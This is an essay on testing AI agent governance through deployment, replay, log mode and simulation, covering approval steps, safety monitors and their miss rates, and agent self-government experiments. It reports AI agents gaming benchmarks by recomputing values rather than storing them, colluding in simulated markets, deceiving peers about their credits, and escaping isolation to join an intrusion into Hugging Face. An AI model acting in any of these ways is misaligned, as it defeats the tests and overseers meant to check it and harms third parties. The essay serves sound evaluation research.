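# Testing AI agent governance in live deployment and in simulation: what each can show

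## What is tested, and in what settings

An AI agent is a language model that takes actions through tools, over many steps, with limited human input. For example, a system that looks up an order, checks the refund policy, pays the customer and sends a refund letter is an agent, but a chatbot that only drafts the letter is not. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study by the company that develops the Claude models, uses a broader definition that includes any AI system with tools that let it act, however closely a person supervises it.

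Like a model that only answers questions, an AI agent can give wrong answers. *Stop Shipping AI Agents on Faith* (2026) points out that an agent can also use the wrong tool, follow a malicious instruction, expose sensitive data or act outside its approved scope. Organisations therefore use governance mechanisms, meaning any rule, monitor, approval step, sanction or collective procedure intended to shape what agents do.

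Some of these are oversight mechanisms, through which people or other systems check an agent's actions. The simplest is an approval step, in which the agent proposes an action and a person decides whether to allow it. *MI9* (Wang, Singhal and colleagues, 2025), a framework for governing agents while they run, describes one for bank transfers. Software monitors the events the agent produces. When the agent calls the transfer tool, the software marks the case "pending approval", and someone in a manager role must approve it within 60 seconds. Otherwise, the software can register a violation and escalate it.

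A monitor checks an agent's actions without a person. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes one for Claude Code, the company's coding agent. A separate classifier, itself a language model, judges risky actions before they run. It first makes a fast yes-or-no decision that leans towards blocking, then reasons at length only about the actions it flagged. It sees the user's messages and the agent's commands but none of the agent's explanations, so the agent cannot persuade it to make a bad decision.

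Coordination mechanisms let several agents share resources or make decisions together. Agents that share a computing budget might vote each month on a cap for each agent's use, or bid for computing time in a market where the price rises with demand. The designer of either scheme wants to know whether it reduces shortages and hoarding, which depends on how the agents respond to one another as well as to the scheme.

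### How companies check the agents they run

*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest picture of current practice. It draws on 306 survey responses from people who build agents and interviews with 20 deployment teams, all collected between April and November 2025. Of the survey responses, 86 concerned systems in production or in a pilot, and every question was optional, so individual results rest on fewer answers. Among 60 systems, 68 percent took at most ten steps before a person intervened. Of the 31 respondents who described their evaluation methods, 74 percent relied on people to check outputs, 52 percent used a language model as judge and 42 percent used fixed rules.

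Fifteen of the 20 interviewed teams had no benchmark (a curated set of tasks with expected outputs) and relied on user feedback, production monitoring and A/B tests (live comparisons of two versions). Teams mostly managed risk by limiting the damage an agent could do. They released it to their own employees first, gave it read-only access, or tried its changes in a sandbox before they reached production. Pan and colleagues recruited respondents largely through their own networks and ask readers to treat the results as qualitative evidence rather than fixed estimates of prevalence.

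Newer figures also suggest that humans are usually involved, but they raise a doubt about the quality of that involvement. In February 2026 Anthropic published an analysis of 998,481 tool calls by its customers' agents. About 80 percent came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, 73 percent appeared to have a human in the loop, and 0.8 percent looked irreversible. Claude made these classifications from one provider's traffic, without access to any review further downstream. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by August users were approving 97 percent of the agent's permission prompts, and a quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips the prompts. Formal governance also lags behind expected use. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) cites a Deloitte survey in which 74 percent of companies expected to make at least moderate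 use of agents within two years, while 21 percent reported a mature governance model for them.

An approval rate of 97 percent could mean that nearly all the commands were harmless or that the reviewers had stopped checking them. It also does not show how much harm would have occurred without an approval step.

### The quantity a test seeks

A hypothetical company has 200 AI purchasing agents that together make 10,000 payments a month. Of these, 100 are improper: duplicates, payments to the wrong supplier, and purchases nobody authorised. The company is considering sending every payment above $500 to a human reviewer.

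What it needs to know is a difference. Let Y₁ be the number of improper payments that go out in a month with the review step, and Y₀ the number that go out in the same month without it. Then

effect = Y₁ − Y₀

for this company's agents, suppliers and reviewers, since that is the population in which the rule will operate. Suppose that 60 of the 100 improper payments exceed $500 and that the reviewers catch half of those. Then Y₁ is 70, Y₀ is 100, and the effect is −30. Even flawless reviewers could not push it past −60, because the rule never touches the smaller payments. The company also needs the same subtraction for the costs: hours of review, late deliveries, legitimate purchases that a reviewer wrongly refuses.

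Each month happens only once, with the rule or without it, so we can observe only one of the two numbers. Every test uses a substitute for the other number, and its result is wrong when the substitute differs from that number.

Suppose the company switches the review on in March and improper payments fall from 100 to 70. If it also moved its agents to a newer model that month, the new model, rather than the review, could account for the whole fall. The model change is a confound, which is something other than the mechanism that differs between the compared conditions and could explain the result. Internal validity is how far a study shows that the mechanism caused the observed difference. External validity is how far the result holds outside the setting that produced it. A careful experiment with invented invoices might have high internal validity but low external validity if real suppliers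 send messier invoices.

### Seven settings, from script to full deployment

Applied to the payments rule, the available settings run roughly as follows, from the least realistic to the most.

| Setting | What the company does | What is real | What is constructed or missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted simulation | Writes payment cases, some improper, and applies the rule to them | The rule, and sometimes the agent's model | Payments, suppliers, reviewers, consequences |
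| Sandbox with real software | Lets agents work in a copy of the purchasing system | The software and the agents' choices | Orders, suppliers, money |
| Replay | Starts from last month's records and lets a new rule or model act on them | The recorded starting points | Whatever would have followed from the new action |
| Log mode | Runs the rule on live payments and records which it would have held | Agents, payments, suppliers | The hold itself, and the reviewer's decision |
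| Laboratory with real accounts | Gives a few agents working accounts and small balances | The accounts and the payments | The errands, the staff who request them, the scale |
| Limited release | Switches the rule on for 20 of the 200 agents | Everything those 20 agents do | The scale, and the choice of who comes first |
| Full deployment | Switches the rule on for all 200 | Everything | A group without the rule |

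The ranking is loose because log mode records every real payment without stopping any, while a laboratory trial can stop real payments, but only on errands the researchers made up.

MI9, a framework tested on scripted scenarios, combines six components, including a risk score for each agent, rules about the order of events (such as the transfer approval) and increasingly strict restrictions that end in isolation. Wang and colleagues used versions of Google's Gemini model to write 1,033 scenarios with step-by-step agent logs, produce the governance records and judge the results. MI9 detected 99.81 percent of the violations, compared with 93.98 and 68.52 percent for two combinations of existing monitoring and policy tools.

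The measure closest to what the payments company wants, however, is the share of attempted violations blocked rather than detected, and MI9 scored 57.8 percent on it. The generated logs also followed MI9's own event format, which records when an agent revises its goal or consults its memory. Many real systems expose little of this, and the paper concedes that MI9 would have blind spots in opaque ones. The result therefore supports only the claim that the rules can find violations when the logs contain the right events. Wang and colleagues defend synthetic cases as a way to stage rare, serious failures that limited real logs would seldom contain, but they conclude that validation in live production is also necessary.

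Organisations already base deployment decisions on scripted tests. *Read and Ignore* (2026) reports a test of ten models in public-service scenarios, after which an institution deployed Mistral-Small-2603. This model was one of the least productive of the ten, but no file it wrote contradicted the records or consisted of boilerplate. Unlike that test, which compared agents, a test of a governance mechanism keeps the agents the same and changes the rule.

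The software in a sandbox can cause problems that nobody scripted. In *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities*, Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues (2026) built an online computer-parts retailer with invented customers and orders but a working database and tools, and gave agents 150 customer-support tasks. In one task, the customer wrote a brand name with a space, but the database stored it without one. Three models searched, found nothing and told the customer that the shop did not stock the product. A payment rule would run into similar mismatches in any real purchasing system.

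Replay tests start from real interactions. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes how the company feeds recorded conversations to a candidate model while another model imitates the tools, so that nothing reaches live systems.

Log mode tests a policy on live traffic without enforcing it. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, sells it as a setting in its agent platform, and *Test a policy in LOG_ONLY mode* explains the procedure. The platform evaluates the trial policy on each request but uses only the policies already in force to decide the outcome. It also counts the requests whose outcome the trial policy would have changed. Once satisfied, the operator starts enforcing the policy. The payments company could use log mode to learn how many payments a month exceed $500, and so how many reviewers to hire, but not whether those reviewers can recognise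 an improper payment.

Anthropic tested its own approval step in an experiment with people. It paid 1,053 testers to take part in a coding study in a purpose-built environment. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what, and approving the prompt ran nothing harmful. They refused the command in 143 cases, or 13.6 percent, while the automated monitor blocked 937 of the same 1,053, or 89 percent. The testers' refusal rate also fell with fatigue or habit, from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts.

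The comparison between the people and the monitor has good internal validity because both judged identical commands. Its external validity is less certain. The testers may have been more careless than an engineer at work because they had no code of their own to lose, or more careful because they knew they were being evaluated. Anthropic also had a product to launch, which may have given it an interest in the result.

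Live sessions involve real code and real damage, but they can lack the controlled comparison of a laboratory test. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) records that the monitor was released as a research preview on the Team plan on 24 March 2026, then made generally available on 10 July. In sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged, Anthropic looked for serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested. It found such harm in 6.3 percent of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those with the monitor. But Anthropic did not report assigning sessions to the two modes at random, and people who opt into a new feature may do different work from people who don't, so the difference in harm may partly reflect the work they do. Looking only at flagged sessions could also distort the comparison. A limited release can also affect the comparison group,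 for instance when the same reviewers serve agents with the rule and agents without it.

The monitor's measured miss rate has varied with the source of the test cases. In an earlier evaluation by Anthropic, it missed 5.7 percent of 1,000 synthetic attempts to smuggle data out and 17 percent of 52 dangerous actions that Claude had attempted in real sessions. Because the second set is small, its 95 percent confidence interval is wide, running from roughly 9 to 30 percent. The two sets also contain different kinds of danger, which may explain part of the gap. Anthropic's account of the misses suggests that realism explains some of it too. In most of the misses it examined, the monitor identified the danger but wrongly treated the user's request as consent. For example, when a user asked the agent to clean up a set of code changes, the monitor treated this as permission to overwrite the project's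 history. A tester who scripts a data theft has little reason to include such an ambiguous request.

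## What simulation can show about a governance mechanism

In simulation, the payments company can run the same month twice. It gives the same agents the same 10,000 invoices from the same invented suppliers, first without the review step and then with it, so it measures both Y₀ and Y₁. It can repeat this for hundreds of simulated months and change one part of the rule at a time. If the agents pay fraudulent invoices, the company loses no real money. The results may still have low external validity.

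### Comparing each month with itself

Improper payments vary from month to month even when the rules stay the same, because some months bring more duplicate invoices or dishonest suppliers. This variation can hide the review's effect if the company simulates one set of months with the review and a different set without it. Simulating each month both ways and subtracting one count from the other cancels much of the variation, because a bad month raises both counts.

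Let A be the number of improper payments with the review and B the number without it. The variance of the difference, which measures how widely it scatters from one comparison to the next, is

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2Cov(A, B)

The covariance, Cov(A, B), measures how far the two counts rise and fall together. It equals their correlation times the product of their standard deviations. Suppose both standard deviations are 10, so each variance is 100. If the months are unrelated, the covariance is zero and the variance of the difference is 200. If the months are the same and the correlation is 0.8, the covariance is 80 and the variance of the difference falls to 200 − 160 = 40. To estimate the average effect with a standard error of one payment, the company would need 200 comparisons using unrelated months but only 40 using the same months.

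Testers usually match runs by fixing the seed, the number from which a program generates its random events. Both runs then draw the same invoices in the same order. But the seed does not control the language model's own sampling. A model normally picks each word at random from several likely ones, often on a provider's servers, so the same agent might query an invoice in one run and pay it in the other. The runs then have different histories, which weakens the correlation between them. At a correlation of 0.2, the variance would be 160, and the company would need 160 matched comparisons instead of 40. Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) built a simulated town for agents. In *Emergence World*, they note that variation from the language model remains even when they switch off the town's live news and weather and hold all other conditions identical.

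*Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026), an experiment on self-government, shows how much pairing achieves. It extends GovSim, an earlier simulation in which agents share a fishery and must limit their catch to keep it from collapsing. Five agents running the same model fish a lake for up to 12 rounds. After each round, the remaining fish double, up to the lake's capacity. Every agent needs seven units of fish per round. An agent that falls short draws on its savings, and when those run out, it starves and leaves the game permanently.

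In the governed runs, agents can also write laws as short Python programs. A software checker tests each law on a copy of the game, the agents vote, and a law that wins a majority runs automatically in every later round. Laws can cap catches, impose penalties, move savings between members or expel a member. Ungoverned agents play the same game and can talk, but cannot make laws.

Rehm ran eight models on five matched seeds each, which gives 40 pairs of runs in each of three environments. A run succeeded if the community completed all 12 rounds and nobody starved, even if the community had expelled members.

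| Environment | Sustainable catch per round (five agents need 35) | Success without laws | Success with laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abundance | 50 | 52.5% | 75.0% |
| Duress | Falls to 32.5 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Fatal scarcity | Falls to 28 | 0.0% | 2.5% |

In 12 of the 40 pairs run under abundance, only the governed community succeeded, and in 3 only the ungoverned one did. If laws made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur about 3.5 percent of the time. But Rehm ran six such tests, which made a striking result more likely to arise by chance, and correcting for that raises the figure to 21 percent. The paper's claim that self-rule helps under abundance is therefore plausible but unproven. If the true effect were the one observed, a study would need roughly 90 pairs for an 80 percent chance of passing a corrected test. Even in simulation, that many runs can be demanding, and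 Rehm advises later researchers to use a different environment because GovSim needs so much computing.

The pairing saved fewer runs than the textbook example suggests. Rehm's counts imply a correlation of about 0.26 between governed and ungoverned outcomes, which cuts the variance of the difference by about a quarter, not the four-fifths in the example. Most or all of this reduction seems to come from comparing each model with itself, since the models differed widely. Under abundance, GPT-5.4 Mini succeeded in all ten of its runs and Mistral Large 3 in none. The matched seeds added no visible correlation beyond this, but only one model had mixed results in both conditions, so there was little chance of seeing any.

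The average also combines results that went in opposite directions. With laws, Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded in four of five runs, up from none, while Mistral Small 4 succeeded in one, down from three. Five runs per model are too few to establish either change, but the average may not apply to a company that uses only one of these models.

### Changing one part at a time

An ablation removes one component of a mechanism and repeats the test to find out which part makes the mechanism work. Rehm describes three variants of the fatal-scarcity game as ablations, but only one of them removes a component. It drops the vote and lets a single "dictator" enact laws. Of the other two, one adds extended reasoning before the agents propose laws and vote, and the other adds a common treasury that starts with 100 units.

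With ordinary voting, 2.5 percent of communities succeeded. The dictator raised this to 15 percent, a difference that could still be chance. Extended reasoning and the treasury each raised it to 27.5 percent. All 11 successful communities with extended reasoning had expelled members, while ten of the 11 successful communities with a treasury kept all five members alive and shared out the reserve. This difference is visible in the simulation's logs but not in the success rates.

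The dictator variant also shows that removing one part of a mechanism can change other parts. Dictators enacted 3.27 laws per run, compared with 3.73 under majority vote and 10.62 with extended reasoning. Rehm acknowledges that this confounds the concentration of power with the amount of lawmaking, and suggests testing a dictator with extended reasoning to separate the two.

For a cleaner test of the vote itself, Rehm took a law from the log of an earlier run, one that could expel a member, and varied when the expulsion would take effect while holding almost everything else constant. When it would take effect at once, the ballot showed who would be expelled, and agents approved the law 8.3 percent of the time. When it would take effect in a later round, the ballot listed no immediate effects, and agents approved the law 54.7 percent of the time. The two votes differed in 226 matched pairs,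 and in 222 of those agents favoured the delayed expulsion.

Voters approved the delayed expulsion more often than the immediate one even when they could read what the delayed law would do. When Rehm replaced the summary on the ballot with the law's full code, approval fell to 35.4 percent for the delayed expulsion and 4.2 percent for the immediate one, and 80 percent of the voters' written reasons for the delayed version mentioned the removal. Hiding the name also explains little of the difference, since only 15 percent of voters approved an immediate expulsion when the ballot didn't say who would be expelled.

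This is strong evidence that the form of the ballot changed these models' votes, since hundreds of matched ballots differed only in a few lines. The evidence covers only one law in one game, but it gives designers of approval steps a reason to test what the approval screen displays as well as who has the power to approve.

Ruan and Zhang (2026), in *AgentCity*, plan to work in the other direction, adding institutional rules in layers. Their proposed economy contains agents with different human owners, who draw on a shared pool of resources to complete projects. Its laws are smart contracts, programs on a blockchain that carry out agreed terms automatically. The experiment has four configurations:

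| Configuration | What it adds |
|---|---|
| Baseline | Nothing: agents have no rules or contracts |
| Emergent | Discussion, memory and written norms that no contract enforces |
| Structural | Laws that the agents pass and smart contracts enforce |
| Full | Economic rewards and penalties, and simulated human adjudicators |

Each configuration would run on ten seeds, with 200 agents over 200 rounds. Ruan and Zhang would make 15 percent of the agents adversarial from the start. At round 100 they would add 15 more adversarial agents, remove 20 agents with high reputations and mark one completed project as a failure. They also set the criteria for failure in advance. They predict that the full system will complete more than 80 percent of its project milestones, and they would treat a rate below 50 percent as failure. If the baseline completes more than 60 percent, they would take it as a sign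 that governance was unnecessary.

They argue that each step adds one main layer and so reveals its causal contribution, but the last step adds both financial incentives and adjudicators, so a gain there could come from either. Each layer's apparent contribution also depends on the order in which the layers are added. Suppose that in the payments company a review step or a monitor alone would prevent 20 improper payments, and the two together would prevent 25 because they catch many of the same ones. If the company adds the review first, the review appears to prevent 20 and the monitor 5. If it adds the monitor first, those numbers swap. A full factorial design, which tests every combination, avoids this problem, but with three components it needs eight configurations instead of four.

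AgentCity has no reported results yet, so its predictions about enforcement and accountability remain hypotheses. Ruan and Zhang's design still listed the main language model as undecided, and in September 2026 Rehm wrote that AgentCity "reports no completed evaluation".

### Written rules against enforced rules

A smaller experiment, reported in *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026), has already compared a rule that agents only read with one that software enforces. It used a Cournot market, a standard economic model in which firms choose how much to produce and the price falls as total output rises. Two firms, each run by a language model, make the same two products over many rounds. They can earn more by dividing the market, with each largely leaving one product to the other. Earlier research had found that language models do this without instructions to collude.

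In the first condition, the firms faced no governance. In the second, their instructions included a fixed text forbidding collusion. In the third, software monitored the public market data for signs of collusion and penalised firms with a warning first, then fines of 35, 75 or 100 percent of the round's profit, and finally suspension from the market. Firms could recover their standing by changing their behaviour.

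The designers chose these penalties to make collusion unprofitable. Their condition for deterrence is

pS ≥ Δπ

where p is the probability that the evidence triggers a penalty, S is the expected loss from that penalty, and Δπ is the extra profit from colluding. If collusion earns a firm an extra $300 and the software catches it half the time, the expected penalty must be at least $600. In a live market, an operator would struggle to measure any of these quantities. In a simulation, the tester can calculate the competitive outcome, set the penalty and record every detection.

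The six model configurations were three pairs of identical models and three mixed pairs. Each condition had 90 runs, and Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues graded each run for collusion from 0 (no evidence) to 4 (severe).

| | No governance | Written prohibition | Enforced penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean collusion grade | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
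| Mean total profit | 79,829 | 76,711 | 66,815 |

The written prohibition had little effect overall, and when both firms ran GPT-5 Mini, the mean grade rose from 2.93 to 3.60. Enforcement lowered the grade in all six configurations, and the software issued at least one warning or penalty in 81 of the 90 enforced runs. Compared with no governance, enforcement lowered the grade by 1.28 standard deviations overall, a large effect. AgentCity's planned ten seeds per configuration could still easily miss an effect of that size, since Ruan and Zhang calculate an 80 percent chance of detection only for effects of 1.5 standard deviations or more.

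Runs with the same models resemble one another, so the 90 runs are not 90 independent tests of language models in general. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues therefore also ran a test that treated each of the six configurations as one observation. The p-value was 0.031, the lowest such a test can produce with six observations. More runs of the same six configurations would make their averages more precise but would provide little evidence about other configurations.

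A more serious weakness is that the enforcement software and the collusion grade rely on the same two measures: concentration, or how far a single firm dominates a product, and specialisation, or how far a firm focuses on one product. Fines for specialising give firms a reason to specialise less, which improves their grade. The improvement shows that firms responded to the penalties, but it doesn't establish that buyers got a competitive price. If each firm made half of a monopolist's output of both products, the grade would show no collusion while buyers paid the monopoly price. The software has a separate alarm for suspiciously similar quantities, but the grade does not include it. The fall in profit suggests more competition, though the fines could account for part of it. Comparing the prices buyers paid would be a better check, because neither the alarms nor the fines depend directly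 on price.

The designers chose their penalties in pilot runs. They screened several candidates, tried the best on a second family of models, tested variations on the chosen version and then locked it before collecting the reported results. Locking it stopped them from choosing whichever rules happened to do well in the final runs. But the pilot runs also fitted the penalties to this particular market, whereas the written prohibition was a single fixed text that better wording might have improved.

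The enforced condition also differed from the written one in that the software sent both firms a notice each round with their status, the possible penalties and advice on how to recover. Some of the improvement could have come from this repeated information rather than from the fines. A condition with the notices but no fines would separate the two effects, and it would be easy to add in a simulation.

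### How much one run can establish

Long simulations of whole societies tend to cost more per run, so researchers may be tempted to draw conclusions from very few runs. In Emergence World, ten agents live in a town with more than 40 locations and over 120 tools, and must maintain their energy and resources to survive. At the town hall they can propose rules, share out resources, create new agents or remove existing ones. A proposal passes with 70 percent of the vote. Akkil and colleagues compared five such societies over 15 days. Four societies each ran on a different model, and the fifth used a mix of all four models.

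The outcomes differed widely between societies. All ten agents survived in the society that ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, where they committed no crimes and cast 332 votes on 58 proposals, with 98 percent of the votes in favour. All ten Gemini 3 Flash agents also survived, but crimes accumulated throughout. The Grok 4.1 Fast society died out within four days amid violence and arson. The GPT-5-mini agents never voted, and none survived. Three agents survived in the mixed society.

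Akkil and colleagues write that they ran every configuration several times and that the broad pattern was consistent, but they publish figures from only one representative run of each. They don't report the number of runs or the spread between them in the main text. They say they make no statistical claims about how the models rank.

A single run can show that an outcome is possible, but not how often it happens. The Grok society shows that agents can destroy themselves under a constitution that forbids violence and gives them the power to govern. After one success in one run, a 95 percent confidence interval for the true success rate stretches from 2.5 to 100 percent. The ten agents cannot be counted as separate trials, because they live in the same town and affect one another's survival. In the fishery experiment, communities of Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents under abundance and without laws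 succeeded in three runs out of five, so a single run could have produced either outcome. The unreported repetitions in Emergence World make a fluke less likely, but readers cannot calculate a rate from "several" consistent runs.

More repetitions would still not show the effect of the 70 percent threshold, because all five societies had it. The experiment compares models under one set of institutions. To measure that effect, the researchers would need to run the same model from the same starting state with, say, a simple majority in some runs and 70 percent in others.

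Grok agents had a violation rate of 4.6 percent in a town with only Grok agents, but 0.4 percent in the mixed town. Akkil and colleagues interpret the lower rate as the influence of better-behaved neighbours. That is possible, but the mixed town had only three Grok agents, and agents running the same model can behave very differently. Two of the town's three Gemini agents committed 216 of its 237 recorded violations, while the third committed three. With so few agents and only one published run, individual roles and chance events could also explain much of the difference in Grok's rates.

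### Complete records and contained failures

Someone testing a governance mechanism in simulation can often check what really happened. Akkil and colleagues used a language model to search the agents' speech, plans and diaries for deception, then compared its accusations with the town's accounts and action logs. In the mixed society, the model flagged 28 cases. The records confirmed 12 and contradicted 7, and the other 9 concerned claims that nobody could verify. Some of the false alarms were accurate reports of thefts and arson. A company that used such a monitor on live agents would often have no equally complete record to check the accusations against.

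Agents in the Claude society had committed no crimes, but in the same audit the accounts showed 18 cases in which an agent asked others for credits and falsely claimed to have none. This was the highest confirmed total of the five societies. A test that counted only the violations the designers had built tools for, such as theft and assault, would have missed these cases.

A simulation also lets researchers cause disasters on purpose. In Emergence World they can introduce a malicious agent, a phishing attack or a sudden shortage and watch whether the damage spreads. If the society collapses, they lose computing time and can start it again. But failures stay harmless only while the containment works. Törnberg (2026) recalls in *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* that about 1,200 OpenAI agents, which were supposed to be working in isolation during a cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026,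 found a way to communicate. About 700 of them took part in an unauthorised intrusion into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

### The case for experiments on AI institutions

Törnberg takes this incident as evidence that aligning agents one by one is not enough, and that researchers should study the institutions through which agents interact. He argues that agent populations allow experiments that human societies do not. Two countries with different laws also differ in their people, wealth and history, so it is hard to isolate the effect of the laws. A researcher can create two populations of agents with the same models, tasks and resources, give each a different set of rules, and repeat the comparison many times. Törnberg also recommends factorial designs, because rules that work separately may undermine each other when combined.

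The experiments above support this argument, but they also show that matching reduces the need for repeated runs without removing it, because two populations with identical models and starting conditions can still diverge by chance. Törnberg also warns that agents that share a model may share its errors, in which case agreement among a hundred of them may be little better evidence than the opinion of one.

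His main example is scientific publishing by AI agents, where institutions built for human researchers may fail. People need time to write a paper, and professional norms encourage them to review one another's work. Agents can produce papers much faster and have no such obligations. One proposed remedy is to require agents' operators to earn credits by reviewing papers and use them to submit their own. An experiment could apply this rule to one population of agents and leave reviewing voluntary in another. Researchers could plant known errors in manuscripts and count how many each population finds.

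Törnberg proposes separate measures of what a population can achieve and whether it stays within human-defined goals and limits, since a rule could improve one and damage the other. Operators might also respond to the credit rule by writing superficial reviews or agreeing to approve one another's papers, so the researchers would need to watch for informal practices as well as formal compliance. An experiment can measure whether agents pursue the goals people gave them, but Törnberg notes that it cannot show whether those goals are legitimate.

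He has also built MoltJournal, a not-for-profit scientific journal to which research agents submit work through a software interface. It puts five of his seven proposed principles into practice. Agents' operators owe reviews in return for publication, editors must account for their decisions, and the journal judges whether a paper is sound separately from whether it is important. It also seeks varied reviewers and allows corrections after publication. Its rules are in a versioned, machine-readable constitution, and a public log records activities and decisions.

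Törnberg, who runs the journal, presents it as an illustration and reports no results from it. The journal's log could show how agents behave under its rules, but a single journal has no comparison group. To learn what effect the reviewing requirement has, he would need a second journal with similar agents and submissions but without that requirement.

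## Why a simulated result may not hold in deployment

A simulated month measures how the $500 review step works with invented invoices, suppliers and reviewers. With real ones it may work differently. Robotics researchers call this kind of difference the sim-to-real gap, because robots trained in a simulator often perform worse in the physical world. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents*, apply the idea to AI agents and define the gap as

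gap = score in simulation − score in the real environment

where both scores use the same measure.

The effect of the review step is a difference between two scores, so some errors cancel. Suppose the simulation leaves out the 40 improper payments below $500. The review then cuts the count from 60 to 30 instead of from 100 to 70. Both counts are 40 too low, but the effect of −30 is correct. If the simulated reviewers instead catch all 60 remaining improper payments, the simulated effect is −60, twice the true effect. A simulation can therefore omit cases the mechanism doesn't affect, but it has to be right about whatever the mechanism changes.

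### Four sources of the gap

Liu and colleagues sort the possible differences by the parts of a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical description of an agent that acts step by step. At each step, the agent receives an observation and chooses an action. The environment then moves to a new state (a transition), and the agent receives a reward. Observations, actions, transitions and rewards can each differ between a simulation and real use, and a difference in any of them can make the $500 rule fail.

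Observations in simulation and deployment differ if every simulated invoice is in dollars but some real suppliers bill in pounds. A rule that compares only the number on the invoice with 500 will pass a bill for £450, even though £450 is worth more than $500 at recent exchange rates.

A simulated result may also not hold when users in deployment write in a different language. Liu and colleagues cite tests in which users wrote requests in several languages, but the tools accepted values only in a fixed form, usually English. The models often chose the right tool but filled in a value in the user's language, which made the call invalid. GPT-5's error rate rose from 13.5 percent with English requests to 28.5 percent with Chinese ones, and Qwen3-Next-80B's rose from 5.5 to 46.5 percent. All five models made fewer errors in Igbo than in Chinese, although far less Igbo text exists online, so testers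 cannot safely predict how much errors will increase from how common a language is.

Deployed agents may be able to take actions that the simulated agents could not. For example, the simulated agents might have a single payment tool, while the deployed ones can also order through a supplier's website with a saved company card. A rule that checks only the payment tool would not cover the card purchases. Liu and colleagues recommend adding redundant and misleadingly labelled tools to tests, since real systems contain many overlapping tools.

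What happens after an agent requests a payment will differ between simulation and deployment if the simulated reviewer answers immediately. A real reviewer may take until the next day, by which time the request has expired and the agent has sent another. If two reviewers each approve one of the requests, the approval rule has caused a duplicate payment, one of the errors the company wanted it to prevent.

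The reward, or measure of success, differs between simulation and deployment if the simulation counts only improper payments, because the company also needs its parts to arrive on time. When a supplier ships only after payment, a two-day hold on the payment can stop a production line, and the simulated score will not reflect this. Liu and colleagues argue that agents often learn to maximise accuracy while ignoring delay and cost, because training and tests leave those out.

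Some problems fit more than one category. For example, a slow reviewer delays the agent's action and also changes how the environment responds to it. The four categories therefore work better as a checklist than as a way to divide the blame for a failure.

### What people want and what they write down

A realistic environment does not help if the tester has written down the wrong goal. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI agent that was asked to speed up a key-value store, a simple database that saves a value under a name and returns it on request. The agent's version handled about six times as many requests per second and passed every correctness test, but it did not store the data. The benchmark generated its values from a starting number by a predictable method, so the program kept that number and recalculated each value when asked.

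Krentsel and colleagues find two faults in this test. The requirements did not state that the store must keep whatever values users supply, which is a requirement gap, a difference between what people want and what they have written down. The benchmark also used predictable values, whereas real users can store anything. This is a model gap, a difference between the conditions a test assumes and those in production. ("Model" here means a representation of the environment, not a language model.) Unpredictable test values would have exposed this shortcut, but the requirement would still have been missing.

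More realistic tests can leave room for other shortcuts. *The Time is Here for Just-in-Time Systems* (2026) describes experiments in which AI agents built custom key-value stores. One test used real recorded requests to Tencent's photo service. A coding agent working without the project's auditing system stored only a prefix for each entry and recomputed the value on request. In another test, the agent postponed part of the work until a validation phase that the benchmark did not time.

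The $500 rule may also have a requirement gap. Suppose the company wants a person to review every large commitment, but writes the rule as "every payment above $500". An agent then signs a one-year software contract at $150 a month, which commits the company to $1,800 without any payment reaching the threshold. A simulation that counts breaches of the written rule will record none, however realistic its suppliers are. To find the gap, someone has to compare the outcome with what the company wanted.

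A test can also miss breaches of a written requirement, even under the conditions the test assumes. Krentsel and colleagues call this an evaluation gap, and more thorough tests or a mathematical proof can close it. They argue that nobody can generally certify that the requirement and model gaps are closed. Requirement gaps can remain because people often discover what they want only when they see a result. For example, a manager may not realise that refunds need human approval until an agent processes its first four-figure refund. Model gaps can remain because a tester cannot find everything a model of the world leaves out by reasoning within that model.

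Some systems can be tested on every possible input. An engineer can specify the correct sum for every pair of inputs to a small adding circuit and check them all, but a purchasing department has no complete list of the cases it will face.

Some model gaps arise simply because the test exercises the wrong piece of software. *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (2026) found that in 75.3 percent of all failed runs, the coding agent had either skipped a relevant check of what the user would experience or tested a helper or stand-in instead. In one example, an internal routine passed its test while the live service still used the old behaviour. The payments company could make the same mistake if it tested its approval function thoroughly while some real payments still passed through an older program that never calls it.

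### Simulated people

The payments company's simulation can include the agents it plans to deploy, but not its reviewers, suppliers and staff, so language models may have to play them.

Zhang, Zhang and Zhao (2025), in *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions*, tested how well such substitutes match people. They gave 11 language models the tasks from nine published experiments in operations management, such as deciding how much stock to order or how much to bid in an auction, and compared the models' answers with data from human participants in a recent large replication. A model counted as reproducing an experiment if it showed the same effects in the same direction, with p-values below 0.01. The best two models, both from the Qwen 2.5 family, reproduced seven of the nine.

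But a simulation can get the direction of an effect right and its size wrong. In one experiment, participants forecast demand, and the researchers measured how far each new forecast moved in response to the last error. When demand was stable, an ideal forecaster would have ignored the error, but people moved by 59 percent of it and GPT-4 by 16 percent. When demand was unstable, an ideal forecaster would have moved by 94 percent of the error, while people moved by 89 percent and GPT-4 by 33 percent. GPT-4 therefore reproduced both human biases, overreaction in the stable case and underreaction in the unstable one. However, its underreaction was much larger, at 61 percentage points short of the ideal compared with 5 for people.

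The models' answers also varied too little. People's stock orders ranged widely, while even strong models kept choosing the same few values. For Llama 3.3 70B, this difference in spread accounted for more than 70 percent of the measured mismatch in four of the nine experiments.

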